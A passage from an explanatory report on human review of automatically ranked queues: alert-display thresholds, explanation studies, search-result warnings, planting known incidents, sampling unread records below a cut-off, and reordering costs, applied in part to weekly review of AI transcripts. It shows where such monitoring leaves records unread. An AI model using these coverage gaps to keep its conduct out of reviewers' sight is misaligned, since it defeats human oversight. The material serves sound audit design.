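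The simulation assumes that analysts follow a different rule for each display. With only a label, they escalate alerts that have at least a 50% probability of being malicious. With uncorrected confidence figures, the threshold is 70%. With the proposed display, it is 9.1%, which is the right threshold if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm (1 ÷ 11). The study applied these rules to the outputs of two detection models, a logistic regression and a random forest.

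| Assumed display | Logistic regression: missed attacks / false alarms | Random forest: missed attacks / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Label only (50%) | 23,693 / 12,959 | 27,400 / 12,034 |
| Uncorrected confidence (70%) | 32,490 / 9,285 | 27,509 / 7,681 |
| Proposed display (9.1%) | 2,286 / 20,396 | 77 / 18,007 |

A much lower threshold will always reduce misses and increase false alarms, so the last row mainly shows what happens if analysts follow the display's recommendations. The study doesn't test whether they would. Chowdhury and Tanvir describe a 40-person experiment that could test this, but leave it for future work.

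The uncertainty label has no effect in the simulation. It is supposed to make analysts escalate doubtful alerts below the 9.1% threshold, but an alert counts as highly uncertain only if its probability is between 45% and 55%, far above that threshold. The results also don't consistently support the claim that uncorrected confidence does harm. For the random forest, uncorrected confidence produced a slightly lower total cost than the label alone, because the drop in false alarms outweighed the few extra misses.

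In a small test reported in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025), 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students each classified 16 simulated alerts. The AI system's recommendations came with four kinds of explanation, and each participant saw four alerts with each kind. Rajhans works for the security company Palo Alto Networks.

| Explanation | Correct decisions | Time per alert | Reported workload (0–100) |
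|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 seconds | 37.5 |
| Short written reason | 71% | 16.7 seconds | 42.1 |
| What would change the recommendation | 78% | 21.2 seconds | 58.3 |
| Confidence, with an optional written reason | 82% | 19.1 seconds | 49.6 |

Accuracy was 17 points higher when the confidence display came with an optional reason, and each alert took less than a second longer. That would be well worth the extra time if it held up in practice, but each percentage comes from only 96 decisions. The test also had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether a confidence display alone is better than no explanation.

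Rajhans also does not report how often the AI system's recommendations were right. If they were usually right, an explanation could improve accuracy just by persuading people to agree, and novices sometimes accepted the written reasons uncritically. A better test would include enough wrong recommendations to measure whether people reject them more often with an explanation than without one.

### Warnings

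A warning is easy to add and doesn't delay anything, but one about a whole list can make people doubt the good items as much as the bad ones.

*Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results* (Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman, 2024) reports three experiments with 3,196 people who saw imitation search pages about Covid-19. Participants clicked the result they would use to answer a question, then rated how much they trusted one or more of the results. The accurate results appeared in random order, and some pages included a false result near the top.

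The third experiment, with 1,200 people, added warnings. One group saw Google's banner saying that results are changing quickly, another saw a banner saying that the sources' reputations were unknown, and a third saw no banner. The banner about reputations lowered trust in accurate results from 2.72 to 2.47 on a five-point scale. Google's banner had no detectable effect.

Too few people rated the false results to show whether the reputation banner also lowered trust in them. There was little misplaced trust for a warning to reduce, because the ratings people did give were already close to the bottom of the scale, and only 2.6% of those who saw a false result across all three experiments clicked on it.

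The reputation banner seems to have made people more reluctant to accept results as true (a stricter criterion, in signal detection terms), with no sign that they got better at telling true from false. Williams-Ceci and colleagues call this a possible backfire. It may also have been reasonable, since the experimenters had attached unfamiliar sources to the results, and people have good reason to trust a source less when they learn that its reputation is unknown.

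Neither banner significantly changed the effect of position. For each place down the page, the odds of a click on an accurate result fell by 17% without a banner, 14% with the reputation banner and 21% with Google's. The effect did differ between the two banners.

Position also had no detectable effect on trust in any of the three experiments, even though it strongly affected clicks. As with Expedia's hotels, the order changed what people opened more clearly than how they judged it. If that is also true of a particular queue, its reviewers may not need a warning against trusting high ranks.

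The main evidence for warnings is the British experiment by Epstein and colleagues, in which alerts about biased search results weakened the effect of those results on voters. A warning about bias may work better than a general one because people can act on it. Someone who learns that a page favours one candidate can look for results about the other, but someone who learns only that a page may be unreliable doesn't know which results to doubt.

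Warnings on individual items can also affect how people judge the items without warnings. Williams-Ceci and colleagues describe a study by Pennycook and colleagues in which people who saw warning labels on some headlines assumed that the unlabeled headlines were accurate. Similarly, a reviewer working through a queue may take the absence of a flag as a sign that a record is safe. Labeling records that the system didn't assess as "not checked" might help, though that too is only a proposal.

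### Planting known incidents

Planting records with known answers, as in the hospital study of mammograms, can also show whether a reviewer missed a planted incident because they never opened it (a coverage problem) or because they opened it and closed it (a judgment problem).

Suppose the company plants two incidents a week among the records the reviewer reads. After ten weeks the reviewer has escalated 16 of the 20, or 80%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 56% to 94%, so 20 incidents are enough to detect a serious problem but not to compare two good reviewers. Planting incidents low in the list would test reviewers where they expect few incidents and their criterion for escalating is likely to be strictest.

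Two extra records add only 5% to a week's reading of 40. But if the reviewer read all of the lower 160 records, two planted incidents would raise the prevalence there from 1.9% to 3.1%, which could make the reviewer readier to label a record an incident. The planted incidents must be about as hard to recognise as real ones in the same part of the list, because obvious ones would make the reviewer look better than they are.

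Someone has to remove the planted records before colleagues waste time on them. In a live security queue, this means cancelling the escalation before anyone shuts down a server because of a test.

### Sampling the unread records

Planted incidents test the reviewer, but they can't show how many real incidents lie below the cut-off. Someone has to read a random sample of the unread records to estimate that number. The sample matters most where a company closes cleared items without anyone reading them.

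Suppose a second reviewer reads 40 of the 160 unread records in the 200-flag case, chosen at random, and finds one real incident. The estimated total is

incidents among the unread records = incidents found × (unread records ÷ records sampled) = 1 × 160 ÷ 40 = 4

With only one incident found in the sample of 40, the estimate for all 160 records is very uncertain, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1 to 18 incidents. The lower limit is 1 because the incident the reviewer found may be the only one. The upper limit is 18 because, if the records contained 18 incidents, a sample of 40 would still include no more than one of them about 3% of the time. With 19, the chance falls just below 2.5%, the usual cutoff for each end of a 95% interval.

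Recall is uncertain too. If the first reviewer found all seven incidents in the top 40, an estimate of four below the cut-off gives a recall of 64% (7 ÷ 11). But across the interval, recall ranges from 28% (7 ÷ 25) to 88% (7 ÷ 8), so the company can't tell from one week's sample whether its ranking is good or bad.

A sample with no incidents would be easy to misread. The invented queue has three incidents among its 160 unread records, and a random sample of 40 would miss all three about 42% of the time. The upper end of the interval would still be 12 incidents in that case.

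Repeating the sample makes the estimate more precise, provided the system and the work it monitors stay much the same. If the company found four incidents in four weeks of samples, the estimate would still be four a week, but the interval would narrow to about 1.5 to 9. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every incident in the sample. If the reviewer catches 80% of planted incidents, the estimate should rise from four a week to five.

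Reading another 40 records doubles the week's work. A company with no extra time could replace the last four records on the shortlist with four random ones from below the cut-off. At the average rate for the top 40, the four dropped records would contain 0.7 incidents and the random four less than 0.1. The company would miss at most about 0.6 more incidents a week, and fewer if the ranking concentrates incidents near the very top.

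Reviewers may treat an audit as a formality if they know its records come from the bottom of the list. Mixing those records into the shortlist, with ranks hidden, would avoid this and make the comparison fairer, because reviewers would approach records above and below the cut-off with the same expectations.

### The wait for the first real incident

Several of these remedies move serious records away from the top, so people read the first real incident later. Suppose the seven incidents in the shortlist are ranked 1, 2, 4, 7, 12, 20 and 33, and each record takes five minutes to read.

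| Order | Average place of the first incident | Time until the reviewer has read it | Average place of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system's ranking | 1 | 5 minutes | 11.3 |
| Shuffled within bands of ten | 2.2 | 11 minutes | 12.6 |
| All 40 shuffled together | 5.1 | 26 minutes | 20.5 |
| The 40 in reverse order | 8 | 40 minutes | 29.7 |

Shuffling records within bands adds six minutes to the wait for the first incident and hardly changes the average wait. Shuffling the whole shortlist adds 21 minutes, as would grouping records by a feature unrelated to urgency. The wait for the first incident could be longer with grouping, because the incidents may all be in a group that comes late.

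A single reviewer who works in reverse order reaches the top of the list last. If two reviewers start at the same time from opposite ends, the one who starts at the top still reaches the first incident in five minutes.

The other remedies barely affect this wait. Removing rank numbers or adding a warning doesn't change the order of the records. Asking for a judgment before showing the verdict delays reaching the first incident by 30 seconds, if the extra step takes that long. Adding two planted records and four random ones at random places in the shortlist delays it by less than a minute on average.

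How much a delay matters depends on the queue. Waiting another 21 minutes could harm a patient with bleeding in the brain, so a hospital should keep urgent scans at the top and use remedies that don't change the order. In a weekly review of AI transcripts that are already several days old, a 21-minute delay matters little, so shuffling is worthwhile if it makes the judgments more even.
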